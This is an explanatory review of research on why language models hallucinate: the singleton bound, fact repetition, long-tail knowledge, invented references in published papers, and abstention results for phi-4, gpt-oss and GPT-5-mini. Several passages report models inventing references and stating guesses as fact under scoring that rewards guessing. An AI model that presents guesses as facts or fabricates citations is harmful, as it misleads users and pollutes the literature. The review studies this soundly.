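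Models can still give wrong answers when the floor is zero. They have miscounted the letters in words because they process text in chunks rather than letters. They have also invented references to publications, although most publications appear on many web pages. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the invented references may result from how a model stores information from its training data.

A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors. The error floor allows this because the model's δ is very large. All of its output lies above the threshold, while very little real text consists of those words. The floor also allows a model that only recites random training documents to make no errors. If the missing mass is 20%, that model's δ is about 0.2, which lowers the floor to about zero. Both models are poor at predicting new text, so pretraining steers models away from behaving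 like them. Later training could steer a model back towards abstaining, but tests that reward guessing discourage this.

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a new version of the singleton bound that allows for questions and abstentions. For birthdays, with N training examples, it is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

again with at least 99% probability. The ratio of true to false dates now costs about half a point instead of 82. The sampling term is 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion.

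The proof treats the birthdays of people absent from the training data as if they were drawn after training finished, which is valid because training cannot depend on them. No training method could then have prepared the model for those birthdays.

Adding examples of people saying "I don't know" to the pretraining data does not remove the lower bound on the error rate either. A calibrated model learns how often writers abstain and abstains about that often, but it still names a date the rest of the time. The bound already accounts for abstentions, because the singleton rate includes only mentions that give an answer.

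### How more text can raise or lower the floor

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 mentions of birthdays. Two hundred people have one mention each, and another 200 have four each. The table shows what happens when a developer collects 1,000 more mentions of different kinds, assuming the model is calibrated.

| Training data | Mentions | People | Singletons | Floor under the hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
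| Original dataset | 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 20% |
| Plus 1,000 mentions of the same people, including every singleton | 2,000 | 400 | 0 | 0% |
| Plus 1,000 mentions of the 200 better-known people only | 2,000 | 400 | 200 | 10% |
| Plus 1,000 mentions of 1,000 new people | 2,000 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 60% |

These figures leave out the correction terms, which would be much larger than the figures themselves in such a small dataset. If every count were a million times larger, the corrections would come to about one point.

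Doubling the data can thus remove the floor, halve it or triple it, depending on how often the facts repeat. A model trained on the dataset with the highest floor also learns the most birthdays, 1,400 instead of 400. The floor is high because a source in which new people keep appearing probably contains many more who are not yet in the dataset.

The repetitions must come from new text. If a developer copied the original file, the singleton rate would fall to zero, but the Good-Turing estimate would no longer work. The missing mass would stay at about 20%, because the copy contains no information about how many other people the source mentions.

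The bound also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mention them. A model trained on the dataset with a floor of 0% can still learn only 400 birthdays. If the training data mostly mention film stars but users mostly ask about village doctors, users will get far more false answers than the singleton rate suggests. The singleton rate describes errors on questions that resemble the training data, and data that don't represent users' questions add further errors.

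Kalai and Vempala doubt that any dataset would be large enough to eliminate singletons. In many natural collections, a constant fraction of the entities appears only once, however large the collection grows. The singleton rate can still fall slowly, because it divides by mentions rather than entities. Developers also remove duplicates, which can leave only one copy of a fact, and the minutes of a town meeting may contain facts that nobody ever repeats.

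Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, it can do so only by never going beyond its training data. If a model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of it goes to false ones, because true ones are rare, and if it concentrates its probability on a few, it has no basis for choosing the true ones. Das and Srivastava conclude that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination as long as the model produces anything new.

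*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. It proves that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make hallucinations as rare as one likes. The two results are compatible because hallucinations can become rare without disappearing if the data cover almost everything that comes up. But the proof shows only that such a dataset exists, and collecting one may be impossible for one-off facts like birthdays.

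### Experiments with repetition

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often facts repeat. They used records from the film database IMDb, each of which lists an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They drew samples of 10,000 records, with some repeated much more often than others, and used them to train bigram models, which are very simple models that predict each item from the previous one alone. Each model then generated 10,000 records, and they counted any that did not match a real record as a hallucination.

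As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A hallucination rate well below the singleton rate is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate.

The experiment supports the predicted trend, but a bigram model fails in a cruder way than a chatbot asked for an unknown birthday. The bigram model generates a year based only on the genre, so it easily combines parts of different records. Models that use more of the preceding text hallucinated less but showed the same trend.

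Miao and Kearns then deliberately repeated some examples. In one test, they gave extra weight to 312 records, about 6% of the data, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Giving every record the same extra weight had no effect, because the model's probabilities depend only on relative counts.

They also fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job and employer. In the best-known result, they trained T5-Small on data with a singleton rate of about 28%. When they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times for the last third of training, the hallucination rate fell by about 40%.

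The reduction depended heavily on the type of model. T5 has an encoder and a decoder, like the translation systems that produced the 2018 prophecies, while GPT-2, like most chatbots, has only a decoder. Repetition late in training made the two GPT-2 models hallucinate more, but repetition at the start reduced their hallucinations by 8–10%. Repetition at both stages helped none of the four models.

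The 40% also refers to biographies that the model wrote without being asked about anyone in particular. Miao and Kearns think repetition makes the model very confident about a few facts, so it draws less often on the uncertain ones. But when they asked T5-Small for specific facts, such as a named person's birthday, its accuracy stayed roughly where it had been before the repetition, whereas without the repetition it kept improving slightly. A user who asks for one particular birthday would therefore gain little, because repetition mostly makes the model write more often about people whose facts it has learned well.

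Miao and Kearns use these results to challenge routine deduplication, the removal of repeated text from training data. Developers do this mainly to prevent overfitting, in which a model memorises examples instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. The challenge is reasonable, because removing every repetition may also remove what helps a model learn a fact firmly. But the experiments used small models and fine-tuning on artificial biographies, so they can't show what would happen if a developer stopped deduplicating a large model's pretraining data. Miao and Kearns warn that a model might bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong, and that repetition could harm skills that depend on rules, such as arithmetic. They also suspect that repeating the singletons would work better than repeating random examples, but they did not test this.

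### Singletons and scientific discovery

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) found that singletons can also be useful. A scientific discovery is a true statement missing from the training data, so a model that never goes beyond its data cannot make one.

Kalai and Vempala's assumptions leave almost no room for discoveries, because they make every unseen statement equally likely to be true, and very unlikely. Science is different. Known compounds make some untested formulas much more plausible than others. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a frontier of candidate statements that the data make plausible without settling whether they are true. If γ is the average probability that the frontier statements a model proposes are true, then on average

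discoveries / hallucinations = γ / (1 − γ).

This formula gives the ratio between hallucinations and discoveries. If each proposal has a 50% chance of being true (γ = 0.5), the model produces one hallucination for every discovery. If only one proposal in five is true, it produces four. A model that only makes proposals with a 90% chance of being true makes nine discoveries per hallucination, but they will tend to be small steps from what is already known. The formula covers only the frontier, so wild guesses outside it add more hallucinations.

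The singleton rate limits how much of a calibrated model's output can be discoveries. If the rate is 20% and no frontier statement has more than a 50% chance of being true, discoveries can make up at most about 10% of the output.

For the main experiments, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it. In the materials science task, the models had to give a material's exact formula from its set of chemical elements and a description of its properties and structure. The training data came from a November 2024 version of a public database, and the test materials first appeared in a September 2025 version. A singleton was a set of elements that occurred only once in the training data. In the genomics task, the models had to find the single change to a 200-letter DNA sequence that would produce a given pattern of activity in three cell types. A singleton was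 a DNA sequence with no close match elsewhere in the training data.

The researchers varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% in ten-point steps and kept the number of training examples constant. The share of test answers that the models found rose steadily with the singleton rate, in both fields and for both models. Allowing gpt-oss-20b to reason for longer raised its score in materials science but did not change the trend. Hallucinations also rose when the team tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same version of the database as its training data.

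The link between singletons and discoveries also depended on calibration. When the team trained gpt-oss-20b on the same materials data three or five times, its calibration error grew with the singleton rate, and more singletons no longer led to more discoveries.

A dataset with more singletons could produce more discoveries simply because it is more varied. To test this, the team built training sets of 10,000 examples that always covered 5,000 sets of elements, with singleton rates between 0% and 40%. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, so variety is not the whole explanation. But the experiment does not prove that singletons alone are responsible, because raising the singleton rate also changed how the other examples were distributed. At 0%, every set of elements had two examples. At 40%, 4,000 sets had one example each and the other 1,000 had six each. The gain could come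 partly from those well-covered sets.

The scoring also accepted only the recorded answer as a discovery, so a different material with the right properties counted as a failure. Some of the apparent hallucinations may therefore have been good ideas.

Facts that appear only once in the training data probably help in chemistry because chemistry has patterns. A model can learn something about related compounds from a single compound of unusual elements, but one person's birthday gives it no information about anyone else's. Filtering out rare facts, or repeating common ones until they far outnumber the rare ones, might therefore improve a chatbot that answers questions about people but harm a model meant to propose new materials.

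## Rarely documented subjects and invented references

The singleton bound concerns facts that appear exactly once in the training data. Models' success in answering questions also differs greatly between facts that appear ten times and facts that appear ten thousand times. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured this difference in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* by counting the relevant documents in the models' training text. The long tail is the many subjects that appear only a few times each in the data.

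### Counting the documents behind a question

Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each question using entity linking, in which a program recognises the people, places and things in a text and gives each one a standard identifier. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante Alighieri and Florence. Searching for the question's exact words would have missed most relevant documents, because writers can express the same fact in many ways. The program took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

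The counts of relevant documents are rough, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Accuracy still rose with the counts in every model. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions for which around ten documents were counted as relevant, and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

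People who answered questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the rarest subjects, which suggests that questions about rare subjects are not simply harder. To test causation directly, the researchers chose 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted all the relevant documents from C4, a large collection of English web pages. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on what was left. On questions that originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than one trained on the full collection. The two models differed little on questions with few relevant documents, because the model trained on everything had mostly failed on them too.

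The deletions removed about 30% of C4, so some of the drop may come from training on less text. The smaller dataset can't explain much of the drop, though, since Kandpal and colleagues found that training on even five times as much text usually improves accuracy only slightly.

The experiments measured correct answers, not hallucinations, so abstaining would have lowered a model's score as much as a false answer. But every example in the prompts was a question followed by an answer, so nothing encouraged the models to abstain.

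### Are rare facts missing, or just hard to recall?

Kandpal and colleagues doubted that collecting more text would fix the problem, because different collections tend to cover the same subjects. They ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five collections, and the correlations between the rankings ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Combining collections would therefore mostly add documents about subjects that were already well covered.

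Larger models did better on rare subjects, but accuracy rose slowly, by about the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Extending this trend, the researchers estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over a million times as many as DeepSeek-V3, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ instead, and any forecast so far beyond the data is very rough.

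*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) used 1,400 questions in seven tiers of rarity and again found that accuracy grows with the logarithm of a model's size. The paper's explanation is that if a few facts are very common and most are very rare, a model has to grow by a large factor each time to learn the next, rarer group.

But the leading models of late 2025 had stored many facts that they failed to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact and asked it to continue the text or answer a question about the fact. They then asked for the same fact without the text, in different wordings and in both directions. For example, a model might say where Oasis played their first gig, but not which band played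 its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% when they answered without reasoning first. Rare facts were only a few percentage points less likely to be stored than popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. Reasoning before answering let models recall 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

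The definitions explain some of the gap between storage and recall. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four of the others. The same definitions applied to popular facts, so they don't explain why the gap was so much wider for rare ones.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about open models, several of them much smaller. Depending on the model and language, 67–93% of the facts tested in Arabic and English were unknown, which the paper attributes to missing knowledge rather than failed recall. Even for gpt-oss-120B, one of the largest models in the study, 67% of the facts were unknown in English and 75% in Arabic. The two results are compatible because they cover different models and facts. A small model may never have stored a fact that GPT-5 stored but has trouble recalling.

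The same study shows that a model can lack a fact without giving a false answer. When Llama-3.1-8B lacked a fact, it responded with something like "I don't know" 51.5% of the time in Arabic but only 5.0% of the time in English. It therefore guessed much more often in English, which had far more training text. All five models showed the same pattern, though the size of the gap varied.

A model can also give a wrong answer when it is able to recall all the facts it needs. In July 2026, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a frequent association can override a rarer one. They imagine a description of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity, with Einstein and Fermi as the possible answers. So many texts connect special relativity with Einstein that a model may choose him despite the word "not". In their theory, roughly,

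P(frequent answer) / P(right answer) ≥ frequency of the common association / frequency of the right association.

This makes the strong assumption that nothing in the question leads the model to favour the right association. If the two associations appeared together in the training data, the model may have learned which one matters, in which case the formula does not hold.

To test the idea, Hu and colleagues built 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. The description in each question fitted both scientists until a final fact ruled one out. The error rate ranged from 2.5% for one Gemini setting to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a low reasoning setting got 23.9% wrong. In 61% of those cases, it answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately. Errors almost disappeared when the prompt included both scientists' profiles.

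All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so the errors are not simply slips from obscure scientists to famous ones. GPT-5.2 on a high reasoning setting, for instance, was wrong in 8.2% of those cases and 13.5% of the others. A model has probably learned enough about a famous scientist to rule them out. Hu and colleagues suggest that narrower associations, such as between a scientist and an award, cause the errors. They could not measure how often these associations appear in the training data, so this part of the theory is untested.

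### Why exact wording predicts so little

If models do badly on rarely documented subjects, checking how often a question's words occur in the training data might help predict hallucinations. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (November 2025), using RedPajama-INCITE, a family of open models whose training text of about 1.3 trillion tokens is public. They indexed the text and counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from each question and answer appeared in it.

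The counts only weakly predicted whether an answer was correct. The researchers scored them by how often a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher count than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Counts for the wording of the questions scored about 0.6 on two sets of general-knowledge questions, but had no predictive value on a third set, where the model could read the answer in a passage. The probability that the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor on all three sets.

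Adding the word counts to this probability helped mainly on one set, where it raised the accuracy of the best simple classifier from 64% to about 73%, but some of that gain came from recognising when the model had printed "Q:" instead of an answer.

The two studies counted different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Kandpal and colleagues. One question in the newer study begins "Published on Feb 21, 1848" and asks who wrote the Communist Manifesto. The words "Published on Feb" occur more than 12,000 times in the training text, and few of those pages can have anything to do with Marx and Engels. Kandpal and colleagues counted documents that mention both the Manifesto and its authors, in any wording. They also found that when fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, the number that mentioned the subject did not predict accuracy.

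Rare wording also doesn't mean a fact is rare. In one set of questions, 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences appeared nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens. One missing sequence was the ordinary English phrase "asked king to send him". Models regularly answer questions that contain word sequences they have never seen.

A strong average trend can also be a weak predictor of individual answers. Much like BLOOM, a model might get 25% of questions right when there are few relevant documents and 55% right when there are many. If half of all questions fall into each group, a randomly chosen correct answer has more documents behind it than a randomly chosen wrong one 43% of the time and fewer 12% of the time. The rest are ties, and counting each as half gives a score of 0.66. So even the effect Kandpal and colleagues found would produce a score not far above 0.6 in this simple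 case.

Neither study gives a reliable way to tell which particular answer is false. Kandpal and colleagues have better evidence on what causes wrong answers, because they removed documents and retrained a model. The newer study was only correlational and used fairly small models.

### Giving the model documents to read

In retrieval, a search program finds a document that contains a fact, so the model doesn't need to have learned it. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia passage containing the answer to each question, accuracy rose sharply, especially on rare subjects, and the models did better on rare subjects than on common ones. In a more realistic test, a standard search method called BM25 chose three paragraphs by the words they shared with the question. Accuracy rose for subjects at every level of frequency, and again most for rare ones.

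But search programs can have trouble with rare subjects too. Many modern ones are themselves trained on data to turn questions and passages into lists of numbers, and they look for passages whose numbers are close to the question's. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, found that such programs struggle to tell rare names apart. For a question about the birthplace of Pope John XIX, one returned a page about John X of Antioch, a living patriarch born in Syria.

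The researchers retrained this program on questions about rare subjects. They kept only practice questions whose text a second program could reconstruct from the numbers, because they thought these would be easier to learn from. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 then answered questions correctly. Much better models have appeared since, so only the differences between the rows matter.

| What GPT-3.5 could use | Rare subjects | Frequent subjects |
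|---|---|---|
| Its training alone | 22.7% | 50.3% |
| Passages found by BM25 | 30.5% | 42.6% |
| Passages found by the original program | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| Passages found by the retrained program | 41.4% | 52.1% |

Retrieval raised accuracy on rare subjects in every case, and better search nearly doubled it. Accuracy on frequent subjects had little room to improve, and BM25 made the answers worse, since an irrelevant passage can mislead a model that has already learned a fact. So retrieval is a good remedy for poor coverage only if a suitable document exists and the search program finds it.

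### Invented references

References to academic papers are a good test of how well training data covers a subject because a reader can check whether they exist. They are also hard to produce from memory, since each combines authors, a title, a journal and several numbers, and a model can't work out most of these from the others.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, without search access, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct, 68 were to real papers but had some wrong details, and 17 were invented. Niimi used a paper's citation count as a rough measure of how often its details appear in the training data. Among the real papers, the logarithm of the citation count correlated strongly with how closely the model reproduced the reference (r = 0.75).

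The model reproduced a reference nearly word for word when the paper had more than about 1,200 citations. The model learned titles and first authors from fewer repetitions than journals and page numbers, and it never learned publication years reliably. In an example from marketing, it combined authors, part of a title and a journal from different real papers into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

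Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared well-studied and less-studied topics within a single field. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders: major depressive disorder (extensively studied), binge eating disorder (less studied) and body dysmorphic disorder (least studied). For each disorder, they requested a general review and a specialised one on digital treatments, with at least 20 references in each. They then searched several databases for all 176 references it produced.

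| Invented references | General review | Specialised review | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

GPT-4o invented references nearly five times as often for the two less-studied disorders as for depression. The real references also contained errors more often for the less-studied disorders, with 64% error-free for depression, 60% for binge eating disorder and 29% for body dysmorphic disorder. Many of the invented references looked convincing. Of the 33 with a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, 21 linked to a real but unrelated article.

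This supports the idea that poor coverage leads to invented references, but the evidence is limited. The researchers had no access to GPT-4o's training data and inferred coverage from the amount of published research. They also generated only one review for each of the six prompts. References in the same review are not independent, so the statistical tests probably overstate how certain the differences are.

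Contrary to the expected pattern, the model invented a smaller share of its references on digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder than on those for binge eating disorder, which have been tested in more trials. It also supplied only 17 references on body dysmorphic disorder when prompted for at least 20, so it may have been guessing less.

Newer models still invent references when they have to rely on memory. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested three chatbots in March 2026 with search turned off, asking each for exactly ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. DeepSeek-V3 invented 8% of its references, GPT-5.3 27% and Grok-4 50%. The topics were the same for all three, so the amount of published research can't explain these differences. The models may have learned different amounts about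 the field, or some may guess more readily.

The prompt prohibited the models from fabricating anything but also required ten references. The output showed some signs of uncertainty, as the models left out the identifying number in 54% of the invented references, compared with 26% of the others.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten models gave no formal references in 3,030 answers when nobody had asked for any, and concludes that the request to cite causes the fabrication. The request does matter, since a model can't invent a reference without giving one, but it doesn't explain why references about depression were more reliable than those about body dysmorphic disorder.

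In the same study, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when the researchers kept only references that at least three models had given. This fits the coverage explanation well, because a well-known paper probably appears often in every model's training data, while separate models are unlikely to invent the same fake reference.

### How many invented references reach published papers

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) estimates how many invented references end up in the scientific literature. The researchers checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, most of them from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles.

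The researchers first searched for each title in two large indexes of academic work and matched 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove references to non-academic sources and clean up badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They searched for those in Google Scholar.

Some real references still fail to match, for example because an obscure journal is missing from the indexes. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate from before language models became popular as a baseline and counted only the excess over it, without labelling any single reference as invented.

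The baseline was fairly stable until late 2022. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. The researchers estimate that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 invented references across the four collections, assuming the trends up to August continued for the rest of the year.

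The true number may well be higher, because the method counts a reference as real if its title exists, even if the paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. But anything besides language models that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. Language models are still the most likely cause of most of the increase, since the rate was higher in papers whose abstracts showed stronger signs of AI-assisted writing.

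Training data coverage probably helps explain who receives false credit. Many invented references name authors who don't seem to exist. When the names on invented arXiv references did match real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named on comparable real references. Prominent researchers' names appear often in training text, so a model can easily produce them. However, Zhao and colleagues didn't examine any training data, and the same preference for prominent authors appeared among the real references in the affected papers.

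The number of invented references in papers depends much more on how people use the models than on how well documented the subject is. Computer science, where researchers use AI heavily, had one of the highest rates, although few subjects have more text online. Papers by small teams and less experienced authors contained more invented references. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer earlier papers than last authors on similar papers.

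Most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted references from a model without checking each one. arXiv's moderators also missed about 79% of the invented references submitted to the site, and 85% of the invented references in a sample of bioRxiv preprints were still there when a journal published the paper.

Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that exist only as references in other papers. A model trained on those papers could learn an invented title the way GPT-3 learned "vegetative electron microscopy".

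## Small models that know little: phi-4, gpt-oss and two OpenAI models compared

A model that has learned few facts can still avoid false answers by declining to answer. Some small models do this often, while others almost never do. Much of the evidence comes from SimpleQA, an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions. Most are about obscure facts, such as how many more votes Freeman Freeman-Thomas won than George Sandys in the 1906 Bodmin by-election.

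### phi-4: strong reasoning, weak recall

Microsoft released phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, in December 2024. It is old by now, but *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes in useful detail the model's training data and how the model was trained to abstain from answering.

Synthetic text made up 40% of the roughly 10 trillion tokens in phi-4's pretraining. Other language models wrote it as exercises, discussions and worked problems based on passages in books, code and web pages. Rewritten web pages supplied another 15%, ordinary web pages 15%, code 20%, and books, academic papers and similar sources 10%. The synthetic text had only 290 billion distinct tokens, so phi-4 trained on it almost 14 times, compared with about 1.2 times for the ordinary web pages.

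The developers wanted text that teaches reasoning in small steps. A person writing up a maths problem may put the answer first, but a model can hardly predict the answer before working through the problem. A synthetic solution can give the steps in order. On MATH, a set of competition problems, phi-4 scored 80.4 and its much larger "teacher", GPT-4o, scored 74.6. On SimpleQA, phi-4 scored 3.0 and GPT-4o scored 39.4.

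The choice of training text explains part of this weakness. Abdin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, repeating each source more than 20 times. It matched or beat phi-4's predecessor on seven tests of reasoning, coding and general knowledge, but scored 14.8 points lower on trivia questions. When rewritten web pages made up half of the text, the trivia gap shrank to 7.7 points. The developers also noticed more hallucinations in models trained only on synthetic text, but gave no figures. Textbook-style exercises can teach a model to reason, but repeating them adds no facts about subjects such as by-elections, which the model has to learn from other sources, mainly the web.

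### Teaching phi-4 to abstain

Before phi-4 was trained to abstain, it almost never responded that it didn't know an answer. If asked for the 297th highest ranked tennis player, it would make up a plausible name. The developers decided to put as many facts as possible into the model during pretraining, then train it to abstain when a question was beyond its limits.

phi-4's developers began with trivia questions and ran the model several times on each one to estimate how often it was right. For each question, GPT-4o then wrote a correct answer, a polite refusal and an unanswerable version of the question. For example, "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" could be changed to ask about an invented person named Edgar Greenwood. In the first round of fine-tuning, phi-4 learned to give the correct answer to questions it usually got right, and to refuse those it usually got wrong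 as well as the unanswerable ones.

The two later rounds of training used pairs of responses and made the better response in each pair more probable. If phi-4 sometimes got a question right, a correct answer ranked above a refusal, and if phi-4 sometimes got it wrong, a refusal ranked above a wrong answer. The pairs contained only the first five tokens of each response, which is often enough to show whether the model is answering or declining. Pairs about unknown facts and safety together made up about 1% of one round and 5% of the other.

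This method matches the refusals to what a particular model has learned. Phi-4 should refuse the by-election question, but a model that had memorised the result should answer it.

As the training went on, phi-4 attempted fewer and fewer SimpleQA questions, and its hallucinations fell greatly. But its score fell too. The base model had scored higher than the 5.4 of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model of the same size, while the finished phi-4 scored 3.0. The formula explains why:

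score = 2 × right answers / (all questions + questions attempted)

Abdin and colleagues illustrate the problem with made-up numbers. Suppose a model answers 6 of 100 questions correctly and 94 incorrectly, for a score of 12/200, or 6%. After training, it answers 3 correctly, answers 3 incorrectly and declines 94, for a score of 6/106, or 5.7%. Its score falls slightly even though it gives 3 false answers instead of 94.

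Even after the training, phi-4 sometimes made up a biography when the developers asked "Who is X?" about a plausible but invented name.

### gpt-oss: less knowledge and a lot of guessing

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with about 117 and 21 billion parameters. Both are very good at mathematics. The smaller one solved 92% of the problems from a 2025 American competition without tools. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also gives their results without web access on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The guessing rates in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

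| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA: right | 16.8% | 6.7% | 23.4% |
| SimpleQA: wrong | 78.2% | 91.4% | 75.0% |
| SimpleQA: guessing rate | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| PersonQA: right | 29.8% | 15.5% | 35.6% |
| PersonQA: wrong | 49.1% | 53.2% | 36.1% |
| PersonQA: guessing rate | 70% | 63% | 56% |

OpenAI expected these results because smaller models have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more. The point about world knowledge fits the figures well. The smaller gpt-oss model got fewer than half as many questions right as the larger one on one test, and barely half as many on the other.

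On PersonQA, gpt-oss-20b was less likely than gpt-oss-120b to guess when it didn't know the answer. It gave more false answers only because it knew fewer of the answers. On SimpleQA it was slightly more likely to guess, but its lack of knowledge still accounts for most of the difference in error rates. If it had guessed at the larger model's rate, its error rate would have been about 88%, still well above the larger model's 78%. Lack of knowledge led to so many false answers because all three models guessed on nearly every SimpleQA question they couldn't answer.

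The same model can also guess much more often on one kind of question than another. The guessing rate of gpt-oss-20b was 98% on SimpleQA and 63% on PersonQA, so a single test can't establish a model's general tendency to guess rather than decline to answer.

OpenAI discloses little about the training data. The model card describes a text-only dataset of trillions of tokens, focused on science, technology, coding and general knowledge. OpenAI filtered out harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, and the models' knowledge ends in June 2024. This description gives no breakdown by source and does not mention synthetic text. Some outsiders have guessed that OpenAI used a lot of synthetic text, because the models combine strong reasoning with weak recall, as phi-4 does. That is plausible, but the same results could have other explanations.

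Computing time is a better clue to the amount of training. Pretraining gpt-oss-20b took little more than a tenth of the computing time that gpt-oss-120b did. Yet it uses only about 30% fewer parameters for each token, because both models activate only a small share of their parameters at a time. Unless the larger model used its hardware much less efficiently, the smaller one probably processed several times less text. Its weak recall may therefore come from less training as well as from its smaller size.

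### Nearly equal knowledge, very different error rates

OpenAI published a more informative comparison in September 2025, between o4-mini and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows show their SimpleQA results, and the last two are derived from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Guessing rate | 26 of 78, or 33% | 75 of 76, or 99% |
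| Right when it gave an answer | 22 of 48, or 46% | 24 of 99, or 24% |

For every 100 questions, o4-mini gave two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. An accuracy ranking would place it first.

Accuracy alone does not prove that the two models had learned about the same number of facts, since the newer one (called GPT-5-mini in the *Nature* paper by Kalai and colleagues) might have abstained on many questions it could have answered. Kalai and colleagues tested this by running both models on SimpleQA again, first with the plain questions and then with a note that wrong answers carried no penalty and the model should make its best guess.

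| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so the two had learned a similar amount of what SimpleQA tests. The table also compares GPT-5-mini with and without one added note, which raised its error rate from 21% to 77%. The model's parameters and training data were the same in both runs, so the amount of training data cannot explain the difference.

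GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. With the note, it answered about another 62% of the test's questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points. It was therefore right on roughly one in eleven of the questions it had previously declined, compared with more than two in five of those it had answered without the note. For every 100 questions, abstaining deprived a user of 5.8 right answers and spared them 56 wrong ones. That leaves the user better off unless a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good.

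Nothing suggests that o4-mini was withholding right answers, so its errors were hallucinations, not deception. But stating a guess as a fact still misleads users about how likely it is to be right. A model with little knowledge can avoid this by abstaining, and GPT-5-mini's abstentions show that a small model can be fairly good at identifying questions it is likely to get wrong.

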